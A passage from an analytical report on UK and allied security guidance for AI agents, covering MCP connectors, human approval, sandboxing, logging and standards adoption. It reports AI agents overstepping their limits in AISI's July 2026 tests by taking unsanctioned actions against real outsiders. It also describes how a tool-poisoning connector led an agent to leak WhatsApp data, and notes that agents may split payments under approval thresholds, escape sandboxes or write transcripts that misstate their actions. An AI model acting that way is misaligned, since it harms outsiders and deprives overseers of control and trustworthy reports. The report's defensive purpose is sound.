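The Code, the joint guidance and David C's post do not mention MCP by name. The NSA (2026) released its sheet on 20 May, less than three weeks after the joint guidance it co-wrote with the NCSC. One British text, Defra's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, does address the protocol, but its rules apply only to software projects within the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs.

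The version of Defra's guidance online in May 2026 restricted MCP to designated pilot projects and listed six approved servers, all for cloud services or software development. Defra warned of tool poisoning, in which manipulated tools or data produce misleading output, and told teams to pin server versions where possible. By late October, Defra described the servers as on trial and approved none for general use. Projects needed written approval, could not connect to community or self-built servers, and had to review every tool call before it ran.

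### A connector that changed after installation

According to the NSA, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025 how a connector can turn malicious after a user has accepted it. The researchers took an agent that had a trusted third-party connector for WhatsApp and connected the agent to a second MCP server, which they controlled. This server advertised a harmless instruction at installation but switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new tool description led the agent to expose WhatsApp message data without telling the user or asking for approval.

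The attack worked because both servers fed the same agent and the agent accepted the changed description. It did not depend on a fault in the WhatsApp connector, which supplied the messages because the agent requested them. The demonstration shows that the method works, but not how often criminals use it. IT Brief UK reports research by the software company Island that points to a similar pattern among MCP packages, in which publishers used counterfeit signs of trust and introduced malicious behaviour later. Island is a vendor, but its research gives some reason to think the problem now occurs outside the laboratory.

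A reviewer who examined the second server on the day it was installed would have found nothing wrong. To catch the later change to its description, the firm's software would have to compare the current description with a stored copy of the approved one at every connection, and refuse the tool if a word had changed. This check would still miss a server that changed its code but kept its description.

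### Whether Principle 7 fits connectors

Principle 7 of the Code, on securing the supply chain, partly applies to connectors. It mostly covers the point when an organisation chooses a component.

| Provision | Requirement | Effect on a connector that changes after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Follow secure software supply chain processes when developing AI models and systems | Helps if the firm's own process covers updates |
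| 7.2 | Justify in writing the use of components that are poorly documented or secured | Little, if the connector looked sound when the firm chose it |
| 7.2.1 | Apply mitigating controls and assess the risk of those components | Little, for the same reason |
| 7.3 | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | None, because it covers only models |

DSIT had good reason to say in provision 7.3 that developers who use somebody else's model should test it again and not rely on the maker's results. The same reasoning applies to connectors. Before accepting a new version of one, the bookkeeper's firm could run 50 old invoices and a few forged ones through the agent and compare the results with last time's. The Code does not require this for connectors. The closest it comes is provision 11.2, which recommends that Developers treat major updates to an AI system as a new version and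 test it again. But the WhatsApp demonstration needed only one altered sentence in a tool description, which would hardly look like a major update.

Two provisions outside Principle 7 fit better. Provision 5.1 requires the firm to keep an inventory of its assets, including how they connect, and 5.2 requires it to have ways to track, authenticate and control the versions of those assets. A firm that counts each connector, including its descriptions, as an asset would have most of what it needs. By May 2026 the NCSC was more explicit. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it told organisations to understand the supply chain risk of their dependencies, including tools and integrations.

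A firm cannot keep a connector at a fixed version when the connector runs on the vendor's server, because the vendor decides when to change it. Defra prefers such remote servers for their consistent governance and built-in audit logs, and in May it also counted vendor-managed updates as an advantage. The NSA advises organisations to run servers locally when possible, and always to prefer a local one for private data. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Defra keeps sensitive and personal data out of MCP altogether. The bookkeeper's firm cannot do that, because its work consists of handling invoices and bank details. The NSA's advice therefore suits it better here, provided someone at the firm can maintain a server.

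Keeping an old version also carries risk. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, had a flaw (CVE-2025-49596) that let attackers run their own code through crafted messages. Its developers fixed it in version 0.14.1, but a team that had pinned an earlier version and never reviewed it would have kept the flaw. An approved version therefore needs a review date, and someone has to follow security notices in the meantime.

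### What a short list costs

Defra's six MCP servers let an assistant read tickets, search code and check build results, and teams had to ask for anything else. Defra's case for MCP was that an assistant gives more accurate answers when it has access to the right documents, so each connector it refuses lowers quality somewhat. Reviewing every call is a bigger drawback, because it takes up much of the time that an agent was meant to save.

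A slow approval process can also lead people to bypass it. According to IT Brief UK, Island argued that companies are asking security teams to approve MCP servers faster than their review processes can adapt, while developers can install one with a single click. The NSA recommends regular network scans for unauthorised servers. An organisation with a strict approval list and no scans may know less about its agents than one with a looser list that staff follow.

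The firm could instead decide how thoroughly to review a tool by what it can reach. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that public tools serve public data and tools for financial or health records are kept separate under explicit control. A currency converter would then need only a quick check, while the payment tool would get a thorough one. The groups have to stay separate in practice, which fails in the NSA's example of a simple weather service that somebody deploys without restrictions and later reuses for sensitive data. If the firm connected the converter directly to the invoice agent, the converter's description would be in the same context as `pay_supplier`, and a changed sentence in it could affect payments. The firm could give the converter to a separate agent with no access to the mailbox or the bank, and let only the exchange rate pass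 back as a number.

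## Human approval, sandboxing and the means to stop an agent

An agent with narrow permissions and well-chosen tools can still use them badly. The invoice agent could pay a genuine supplier twice, or send a hundred reminders to a customer who owes nothing. The firm needs someone to check what the agent does, and a way to contain and stop it when the checks fail.

### Three levels of human involvement

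In its August advice the NCSC distinguished three levels of human involvement, Turner reports. The bookkeeper's firm could apply them like this:

| Level | What people do | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve an action before it happens | The bookkeeper confirms each payment |
| Human on the loop | Watch the activity and intervene if necessary | Payments go out while she follows a live list and can halt the run |
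| Human out of the loop | Nothing while the agent runs | The agent pays invoices overnight and nobody reviews them |

The firm could set a different level of oversight for each kind of action, letting the agent read mail without review, watching it while it chases missing order numbers, and approving every payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors suggest sorting actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easily someone could reverse them. A misfiled email does little harm and takes seconds to put back. A payment to the wrong account may be rare, but it is costly and hard to recover.

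For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants human oversight with named people responsible, real-time monitoring and software-enforced limits. Having someone watch the agent and step in when needed would seem to satisfy this. The joint guidance is stricter and tells organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. The stricter rule suits payments better, because someone monitoring transfers may notice a wrong one only after it has gone through.

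An agent can avoid an approval threshold by splitting a payment. If only payments above £500 need the bookkeeper's approval, the agent can settle a forged invoice for £4,500 in nine payments of £500 without asking her. Ordinary payment software can prevent this by applying the threshold to each supplier's weekly total.

The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise a hostile email could lead the agent to treat an unusual payment as routine. They also advise setting agents up to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and the NCSC tells organisations to state in the agent's instructions when it should ask. Both measures leave the agent some judgement. The advice is consistent as long as the agent can request approval for actions that aren't on the fixed list but can never skip approval for those that are.

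An agent may also lose instructions during a long task. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it often compresses older material. The NCSC warns that important constraints could be lost in the process. One might be an instruction to ask before paying a new supplier. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but it also tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone. An approval step inside the payment software still works if the model has lost the instruction.

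### Human responsibility in the Code and the joint guidance

Principle 4 of DSIT's Code covers human responsibility. Besides its provisions on building in oversight, it recommends that Developers make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for (4.2). This matters for approval requests. For example, the agent might send the bookkeeper a request that reads "Harlow Paper, £1,840, matches order, usual account". The model wrote that line after reading the email, so a hostile email may have shaped it. She could judge the payment better if ordinary software filled in the screen, with the account number from the ledger and the order from the firm's own records, and showed the original invoice beside them.

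Provision 4.3 requires a firm that treats oversight as a risk control to verify the measures that support it, but DSIT does not specify a test. A small firm could slip ten forged invoices into the bookkeeper's queue over a few months and count how many she refuses. If she refused eight, the firm would know that its approval step is imperfect, but her true refusal rate for forged invoices could plausibly lie anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

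The agencies recommend human control points throughout an agent's work, including mandatory approval of decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and auditing and reversal afterwards. They also name actions where a mistake would be serious enough to need a checkpoint, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the organisation's network or deleting critical records. Principle 4 has no comparable list, so two firms could both follow it and require approval for quite different actions.

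The agencies recommend giving priority to reviewing actions that a person denied. If the bookkeeper rejects a payment, the firm should find out what led the agent to propose it, because the same email may have affected other payments that she approved.

### The July 2026 tests at the AI Security Institute

The most detailed British evidence on missing oversight comes from tests by AISI, a government body. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation of how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. Agents worked on security challenges in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI made 122 runs with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

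| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Agents went beyond their remit in 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of those with Sol. These shares are poor estimates of what another test would find, because the 19 actions were connected and most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. AISI found no resulting harm and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

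AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download the tools they needed, and deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and both choices had been common practice in such evaluations. Neither model is on general sale in that configuration. Virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep programs apart, separated the agents from AISI's other systems. That barrier held, and no agent tried to break through it.

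Several controls were absent:

- AISI had not set detailed limits on network access, although it used them in all its other evaluations.
- Nobody was watching the runs through monitoring built for the purpose. A general security alert revealed the problem afterwards.
- The instructions did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had thought models with alignment training would not need telling.
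- AISI had not caught a fault in some of the task prompts, which led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules.

The faulty prompts only partly explain why agents overstepped, since they also did so in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Oversight failed in detecting the activity, which dates back to Saturday 25 July and may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. The alert went off on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. The NCSC later suggested that organisations might first run agents in office hours, when more people are around, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

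The NCSC (2026) made the same point about timing in its statement of 4 August. "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough," said Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer. AISI's tests were probably one of several reasons for the statement, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own and, according to the UK Defence Journal, Whitehouse discussed no individual case. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links the August advice to AISI's findings.

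Tests like these are only a partial guide to the risk for a small firm. The invoice agent would normally run with the developer's filters on and a much more routine task, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But switching off the filters was the only unusual part of the set-up. Many firms would have open internet access and nobody watching at the weekend by default.

### When the agent is faster than its reviewer

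Requiring approval makes an agent wait for a person. Suppose the invoice agent can process 120 invoices an hour and the bookkeeper needs two minutes to check one properly. She can check 30 an hour, so after the first hour 90 are waiting. To keep up, she would have to spend only 30 seconds on each and skip most of the checking.

The firm can slow the agent down or send the approver fewer requests. If fixed rules clear every invoice that comes from a known supplier, matches an order and stays under a set amount, perhaps a fifth of the requests remain. That is 24 an hour, which would take 48 minutes of her time, a manageable but unpleasant workload. The rules would then make most of the decisions, so somebody has to check them as carefully as she checks the invoices.

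There is little recent evidence on how well people catch an agent's errors. In AISI's tests the most serious attempt failed because the human maintainer of an open-source project refused a malicious code change. In another case a member of the public opened code they found suspicious in an isolated environment built for such material. AISI credits human review with limiting the damage, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on vigilance instead of a technical barrier. These successes don't show how often reviewers miss errors. The maintainer was also better placed than the bookkeeper, with one proposed change to consider and presumably no agent asking for an answer every 30 seconds.

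Repeated attempts can get past even a good reviewer. If the bookkeeper catches 95% of forged invoices and a fraudster sends 50, the chance that she misses at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. A second barrier of a different kind, such as the rule that payments go only to accounts in the ledger, would help more than better training.

Watching an agent has a different weakness, because a person on the loop can stop only actions that have not finished. A bank transfer may finish before she has read the log entry about it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring, so that malicious behaviour or invented output goes unnoticed. The firm can hold the day's payments until four o'clock, which gives the bookkeeper hours to notice an odd one and hardly affects suppliers. Delay is harder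 to use with an agent that answers customers or defends a network, because it needs to respond quickly.

The agencies also recommend software that learns normal activity and triggers an alert or a pause when something deviates from it. The person then reviews a few pauses instead of watching everything. However, a fraudulent payment that resembles an ordinary one won't trigger a pause, and a cautious setting will produce so many pauses that staff start approving them without checking. The agencies want organisations to assess regularly whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval.

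### Low-risk work only, or higher risk under stronger controls

The NCSC repeated the joint guidance's rule about keeping agents to low-risk tasks in its own May summary, which New Business reprinted, so the rule has the agency's own backing. Under that rule, the bookkeeper's firm should not let an agent make payments, because the work involves money and bank details.

In August the NCSC gave advice on such uses, and recommended a disconnected environment for the riskiest work. The limit on use, which in May had depended on the task, now depended on the organisation's own risk tolerance. Turner reports that where the consequences of failure exceed that tolerance, the organisation should add safeguards, potentially including classifiers and deterministic provers (presumably programs that check by fixed logic whether an action obeys a rule). A firm could follow the August advice and automate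 its payments, provided it had thought about what could go wrong and put enough safeguards around the agent.

The NCSC has changed its position in practice, though it has not announced a change. The guidance in May was that agents should not take consequential decisions in live systems, but by August it listed conditions under which they could.

The change is arguably smaller than it looks, because the joint guidance was never consistent about limiting agents to low-risk tasks. It notes that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and it recommends both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks. Its conclusion advises deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which makes such tasks a starting point rather than a limit. The August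 advice fits this softer version. It is also interim, and the NCSC could hardly rewrite a text it shares with five other agencies.

The timing is still odd, because the incidents between the two texts would seem to support a tighter rule. The most likely explanation is that organisations were going ahead anyway. Professional Security introduces the August advice by saying that they are quickly deploying increasingly autonomous uses of AI. If so, advice on containing agents may prevent more harm than a prohibition that many firms ignore. The drawback is that a cautious firm loses a simple answer to give an impatient director, though it can keep one by treating the May rule as its default and the August controls as the conditions for an exception that a named person has to approve.

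The NCSC returned to ranking by risk in its September advice to security teams, *One does not simply defend agentically*. Dave Chismon begins it with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A defender whose agent disconnects a suspicious server may also take down the payroll system, whereas an attacker need not care what breaks.

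The NCSC's method, as ITPro describes it, is to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the lowest-risk ones first. These often involve advising a person without changing any systems. An agent might start by summarising alerts and only much later be allowed to block an address or shut down a machine. Ranking individual actions is more precise than the May rule, which applies to whole tasks, but it depends on accurate risk estimates. Blocking an address, for example, can look harmless if nobody realises the address belongs to a supplier. Advice also carries some risk if a busy analyst follows it without checking.

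### Containing an agent

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and services a program can reach. Turner and Professional Security both report that the NCSC advises always running agents in a sandbox, while Mascellino links the advice to higher-risk deployments. The broader version is more likely to be accurate, since two accounts agree on it, and it is also safer to follow.

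The NCSC describes the strength of a sandbox on two scales, one for network access and one for computing. The network scale has four levels, and the computing scale is similar.

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Unrestricted | No external access, with a model that runs locally |
| Computing | The agent runs alongside other work with no isolation | Dedicated hardware, separate from other work |

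The highest network level would make the invoice agent useless, because it has to reach a mailbox and a bank. For agents that need connections, the NCSC advises denying network access by default and permitting only the connections the work requires. The bookkeeper's firm would list its mail server, its ledger, the payment service and the company that hosts the model. Any other connection would fail, including an attempt to upload the ledger to a stranger's server.

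The list does not stop the agent from misusing a permitted connection. The agent could still email the ledger to the same stranger through the mail server. Where a list gives too little control, the NCSC suggests a proxy that understands the service and holds unusual communications for a person to approve. The firm's mail proxy might release replies to known suppliers and hold any email with an attachment that is going to a new address. Someone would need to set up the proxy and review the emails it holds, which for a small business probably means paying an IT supplier.

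The clearest lesson from July also concerns network access. AISI had given agents internet access so they could fetch tools. Loading tools and information in advance, as the NCSC suggests for very high-risk work, would have met that need without a connection. AISI has a reason not to go that far, because it wants its tests to reflect what a capable attacker could do. It is now building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, and internet access will need a justification each time.

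Mascellino reports that the NCSC advised keeping the agent separate from its supporting infrastructure and from the inference service, the computers that run the model. If the agent, the proxy and the logging program share one machine, an agent that gains control of that machine, or an attacker working through the agent, can rewrite the proxy's rules and alter the log of that change. If they run on separate machines, gaining control of one doesn't give control of the others.

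The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls themselves and escape the sandbox. It advises several layers of isolation and regular checks of how each is set up. The benefit of extra layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each of two layers has a 1 in 100 chance of being open, both will be open 1 time in 10,000 if the failures are unrelated, but 1 time in 100 if the same mistaken setting opens both. Layers configured from the same template can share a mistake in this way, so they may give a firm less protection than it expects.

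### Logs the agent cannot change, and activity others can trace

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to analyse what an agent is doing almost as it happens, and again later. As sources for this, Turner lists the agent's transcripts and traces, and the sandbox's access logs, proxy activity and network traffic. A transcript contains what the model wrote, which may differ from what happened. The invoice agent might record that it checked an order when the ledger's access log has no such lookup. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors therefore recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that the firm can compare an agent's reports with the system's own logs.

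The comparison is useless if the agent can edit both, so the firm needs to keep the logs where the agent can't edit them, as with the patching agent.

The volume of log entries makes them hard to review in practice. At 120 invoices an hour and ten tool calls for each, the invoice agent would produce 9,600 entries in an eight-hour day, before counting the model's own reasoning. The agencies acknowledge that such logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract useful information. They suggest combining automated analysis with human review. AISI did much the same after its incident, scanning the transcripts of all 122 runs automatically and having experts examine them by hand. That was for a single investigation, and few firms could do the same every day.

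Principle 12 of the Code falls well short of this. DSIT requires System Operators to log system and user actions to help with compliance, investigations and fixing vulnerabilities (12.1). It only recommends analysing those logs for anomalies (12.2), monitoring a system's internal states (12.3) and tracking its performance over time (12.4). A firm could therefore meet every requirement of Principle 12 by keeping a log that nobody reads until a supplier complains. DSIT says nothing there about protecting the log from the AI system it records or monitoring activity live. AISI's general security monitoring went further than these requirements, but the activity may still have lasted three days.

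The NCSC also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace. Turner mentions two emerging methods. One is to send the agent's traffic from internet addresses that support reverse lookup, so that anyone who finds the address in their records can look up the name registered to it. The other is to add identifying information to outgoing communications. A supplier who received forty identical queries from the invoice agent in one night would then know which organisation to contact.

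The agent should not be responsible for labelling its own messages, because it might leave the label off. A proxy can label everything that goes out instead. A label alone is weak evidence of who sent a message, because a fraudster could copy the firm's name, but an address registered to the firm is harder to fake. Tracing works only for traffic that leaves by the expected route, so it depends on the network restrictions holding.

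### Stopping an agent

The NCSC says an organisation "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately if someone detects or reports an incident. Turner adds that ending the agent's program may not be enough, and that organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its communication with the model.

The invoice agent shows why. It may have started another agent to chase order numbers, its software may restart automatically after a crash, and twenty payments may already be waiting at the bank. A workable sequence for the firm would be:

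1. Block the agent's traffic at the proxy, which stops new emails and payments from every copy at once.
2. Cut the connection to the model, so that no copy can choose another step.
3. End the agent's programs, including any agents it has started.
4. Disable its accounts and cancel the payments that are still waiting.
5. Preserve the machines and logs for whoever investigates.

The first two steps need only one switch each if all traffic goes through the proxy. This is another benefit of separating the agent from the services around it.

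Stopping an agent abruptly can cause problems. If it has paid 60 of 100 suppliers, somebody has to establish which 60 before restarting it, and the bank's records are more reliable for this than the agent's memory. The agencies recommend fail-safe defaults and a way to return to an earlier version known to behave well. An unnecessary stop wastes an afternoon if the agent handles invoices, but it could be dangerous if the agent keeps a hospital's systems running, so the operators of such an agent need a manual way of working ready before they stop it.

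AISI contained its incident within about an hour, partly by disabling internal access to its most capable models. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 1,800 actions in that time. Software that detects unusual behaviour can pause the agent sooner, and a person can then decide whether to resume, but that person has to be reachable. Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the security company Checkmarx, compares deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends, and tells Professional Security that someone must be able to stop it "without a meeting". The comparison is fair, though his company has an interest in the subject.

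Provision 6.5 of the Code requires Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for their AI system. This is firmer than anything in the August advice because it is a requirement and includes testing. But DSIT does not say what the plan has to achieve or how fast, so a plan that starts with calling the software vendor on Monday morning could comply. The firm would get more from 6.5 by also applying the NCSC's test of whether somebody can halt the agent at two o'clock on a Sunday, and how many payments would leave before it stopped.

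One firm's off switch would not be enough in a larger incident. According to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*, the government thinks serious incidents with autonomous agents could unfold faster and spread wider than existing emergency arrangements can handle. The NCSC and AISI are helping to develop a response.

### Protecting other people from the agent

Earlier UK advice mostly assumed that somebody was attacking the AI system, as in much of the 2023 guidelines, the Code's requirement to withstand adversarial attacks and David C's post on prompt injection. In May the agencies added the risk of agents that do harm without an attacker, such as the one that disables security updates to keep a server running, but its main victim was the organisation that deployed it. In July AISI's agents put people outside AISI at risk while working on the task it had given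 them, and nobody had attacked the agents.

A prompt injection filter looks for hostile text, but AISI's agents went wrong without any. A network restriction works equally well whether a fraudster's email or the agent's own plan prompted a message. The sandbox also has to protect people outside the organisation. The institute's sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended, but it did not protect outsiders because the agents had open internet access.

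Security teams already know part of this problem, since an attacker who controls a company's computers can use them to harm others. When an agent causes the harm, there may be no intruder to find and remove. The agent's account, tools and instructions are all legitimate, so an investigator may look for a break-in that never happened.

The Code does little for outsiders. It recommends supporting Affected Entities after an incident, but DSIT's awkward definition of that term, read literally, excludes people an agent has targeted.

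Letting each organisation set its own risk tolerance also works less well here. The bookkeeper's firm can sensibly decide how much of its own money to risk, but it is less able to judge how many strangers may receive a false demand for payment, because the harm falls on them and the firm may never hear about it. The maintainer who refused the malicious change in July had not agreed to take part in a government test, and had to catch the problem without AISI's help.

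## How adoption is encouraged without a legal duty

Ignoring the Code or the NCSC's advice on agents is not in itself illegal, so the government has to make following them easy or commercially worthwhile. It has consulted the firms it wants to persuade, taken the Code to a European standards body and linked it to its other codes. It also relies on customers to ask suppliers for evidence, though it has done less to encourage this.

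### What the 2024 call for views changed

Consultation can help adoption because firms that helped to shape a text find it harder to call it unworkable, and because the department learns before publication which demands would put firms off. According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), 68% of the 123 responses came from organisations. Of the individuals, 44% worked in cyber security or IT and 20% were academics. Among the 72 respondents who said where their organisation had its headquarters, 54% named the UK, 26% North America, 11% Asia and 7% the rest of Europe. Officials also held 12 workshops, according to the NCSC's slides on the project, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. The slides list ten responses from industry or trade associations and nine from membership bodies, each of which could speak for many firms.

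Between 83% and 90% backed each principle and 80% backed the overall plan, but respondents agreed less about the roles and the level of detail:

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a voluntary code followed by a global standard? | 80% | 11% | 9% | 116 |
| Do you agree with the roles the draft assigns? | 62% | 29% | 8% | 109 |
| Do the actions give enough detail? | 45% | 32% | 23% | 107 |
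| Do you agree with DSIT's analysis of the alternatives? | 64% | 20% | 15% | 98 |
| Would the baseline have costs or other impacts for you? (organisations only) | 62% | 15% | 23% | 65 |

The 80% amounts to about 93 respondents. Of the 13 or so who opposed the plan, some thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once. DSIT kept the text voluntary because of the scale of support.

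DSIT wrote that "a majority" had found the draft detailed enough, although the figure was 45%. It gave that support as one reason for not adding more specific provisions, and commissioned Sotiropoulos's guide instead. As a result, most of the practical advice on agents is in a document that firms don't have to use to follow the Code.

Respondents changed the Code in ways that matter for agents. DSIT widened the definition of a Developer to include anyone who adapts a model or system, because of feedback about open-source software. The wider definition probably makes the bookkeeper's firm a Developer of its invoice agent. A few respondents proposed the wording on withstanding attacks that became provision 2.2. DSIT also rewrote Principle 4, on human responsibility, because some respondents had misunderstood it and others thought it too burdensome. It cut back the rules on red teaming (testing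 a system by attacking it) after complaints that they were too prescriptive and that no agreed international framework existed.

DSIT reported that, following feedback, it had changed provision 3.4, on continuous monitoring of infrastructure, from a recommendation ("should") to a requirement ("shall"). The change seems not to have reached the published Code, which still uses "should", as does the European standard developed from it.

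Very few organisations that expected costs put a figure on them. DSIT replied that good security costs less than a successful attack, that firms could use the Code to stand out from competitors, and that early adopters would already meet at least part of the future standard. The last claim is the most concrete and has proved largely accurate.

### From the Code to a European standard

DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. The main steps were:

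| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes the Code and its guide |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes the technical specification TS 104 223 |
| May 2025 | ETSI publishes the accompanying guide, TR 104 128 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | The formal approval process runs, and ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
| 14 January 2026 | ETSI announces the European standard |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

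The text barely changed between the specification and the standard, EN 304 223. ETSI (2025) announced the specification as having 13 principles and 72 items that an organisation can track. The standard, published as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), also has 72 provisions, of which 49 contain a requirement and 23 contain only recommendations.

Only four of the 15 provisions under the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring are requirements, compared with 45 of the 57 under the other ten principles. Those three areas matter a great deal for a system that acts by itself, so a firm could meet every requirement in the standard while doing little of what the NCSC advised for agents in 2026.

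None of the standard's provisions mentions agents, and its definitions fit them slightly less well than DSIT's did. DSIT had defined AI partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people have set. Actions appear only in a note explaining that they can follow from a prediction. ETSI adopted the standard on the same day that the NCSC published David C's post on prompt injection, so it could hardly have included his advice.

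Two smaller changes help firms. ETSI's April specification classed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and a quick guide from Google, but the December standard classes them only as useful. ETSI also added notes linking the roles to the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI. Under these notes, a Developer can be a "provider" and a System Operator a "deployer", and an operator that changes the system can also become a provider. This would matter to the bookkeeper's firm if its work brought it under the Act.

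### What European status adds

A British code has no formal standing outside the UK, but national standards bodies must publish or endorse a European standard and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. The Estonian standards body did so quickly. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives 31 December 2025 as the date the Estonian version became valid. Customers in Estonia and suppliers in the UK can now refer to the same document. These duties apply to the standards bodies, so firms remain free to ignore the standard.

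If the European Commission accepts a European standard as "harmonised" with a law, a company that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. ETSI's *Guidelines for Antitrust Compliance* (2021) describe its European standards as the basis for harmonised ones. EN 304 223 doesn't appear to have been harmonised, as the Estonian record lists no directive or regulation linked to it.

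Other European bodies are writing the cyber security standard meant to support the AI Act. CEN's draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026, prEN 18282), went out for public comment on 7 May 2026 and was not yet harmonised. BSI, the British standards body, published a UK draft the same day. According to StandICT.eu, an information site on standards, the draft concerns high-risk AI systems and covers attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. An invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk.

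By choosing ETSI, DSIT got a standard sooner, but one with less legal weight. The Code became a European standard in just over ten months, while CEN's draft only reached public comment in its second year. Some respondents had urged DSIT to work through other standards bodies, and it replied that it would keep taking part in them. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, which gives firms less reason to hurry. The National Law Review reported that month that the amendment delayed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

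DSIT has been slower to update the UK Code. In January 2026 the industry association techUK still expected the promised update "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). As of 19 May 2026, 13 months after the specification came out, DSIT's web page listed no update.

The delay does little practical harm because the Code and the standard are worded so similarly. It mostly causes confusion over references, since the rule on an agent's permissions is numbered 2.6 in the Code and 5.1.2-6 in the standard. Copying the standard exactly would have a drawback, because DSIT would lose its one mention of autonomy in the definition of AI.

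### Signatures from other governments

The NCSC also tries to make its advice more persuasive by getting other governments to endorse it, as with the 2023 guidelines, or by writing it jointly with them, as with the guidance on agents. A supplier that sells in the UK, Canada and Australia can then prepare one answer for customers in all three countries, and cannot easily dismiss the advice as peculiar to Britain.

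The NCSC's first reason for wanting a standard is international alignment on minimum requirements, and it says it works with stakeholders on adoption inside and outside the EU market. One drawback of alignment is that no agency can revise a shared text alone. A foreign agency's signature also doesn't mean that anyone in its country checks whether firms follow the advice.

### How the AI Code fits with the other codes

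DSIT publishes several cyber security codes and expects organisations to combine them. General advice covers every organisation, and further codes cover particular products and technologies as the risks grow. DSIT's AI Code is an addendum to its software code, so a company that sells software with an AI feature falls under both. This should save effort. Under Provision 2.4, for example, a firm is asked to add AI-specific checks to its existing software process instead of starting a new one.

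The Cyber Governance Code sets out actions for directors, who often struggle with cyber security because they lack understanding, training or time, according to the UK government's press notice for the AI Code, *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*. The AI Code has no provisions for boards and refers senior leaders to the governance code. This referral could help because directors control the budget. A technician who wants a separate machine for the agent's logs is more likely to get one if the board has already accepted responsibility for cyber risk.

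The arrangement suits the bookkeeper's firm less well. In DSIT's examples, an organisation that creates an AI system for its own use comes under the AI Code, with no mention of the software code. The firm therefore receives an addendum to the software code, which DSIT wrote mainly for software vendors and which was still a draft when DSIT published the AI Code. Some respondents to the call for views found the modular approach and the number of codes confusing. A small business might reasonably read only one code.

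### Certificates and accredited testers

Independent certification can give suppliers a reason to follow a voluntary code, because buyers trust a certificate more than a supplier's own claim. Fewer than 15% of respondents who answered the question asked for a scheme to certify adherence to the Code. DSIT replied that it was talking to the assurance and certification sector about contributing to the standard, but it did not promise a scheme.

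ETSI EN 304 223 refers readers to TS 104 216 for a method of evaluating AI systems against its provisions. In January 2026 techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development. A method would let different assessors ask the same questions, but certification also needs organisations to carry out the assessments and somebody to check that those organisations are competent.

In August 2026, CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cyber security companies, opened an accreditation called Security Testing of AI for companies that test systems built on generative AI and LLMs. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, CREST assesses a company's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Applicants must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for it at the same time.

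The scope suits agents better than the Code does. It covers the model, prompts, retrieved data, memory, tools, plugins, the software that coordinates them, and other systems that the AI's output influences. A tester working to it would examine how a stranger's email could lead to a payment. Provision 9.2.1 recommends independent testers with relevant skills, and CREST's accreditation could help a buyer find one. But CREST accredits the tester, not the agent, and a test report doesn't show that the supplier meets the ETSI standard.

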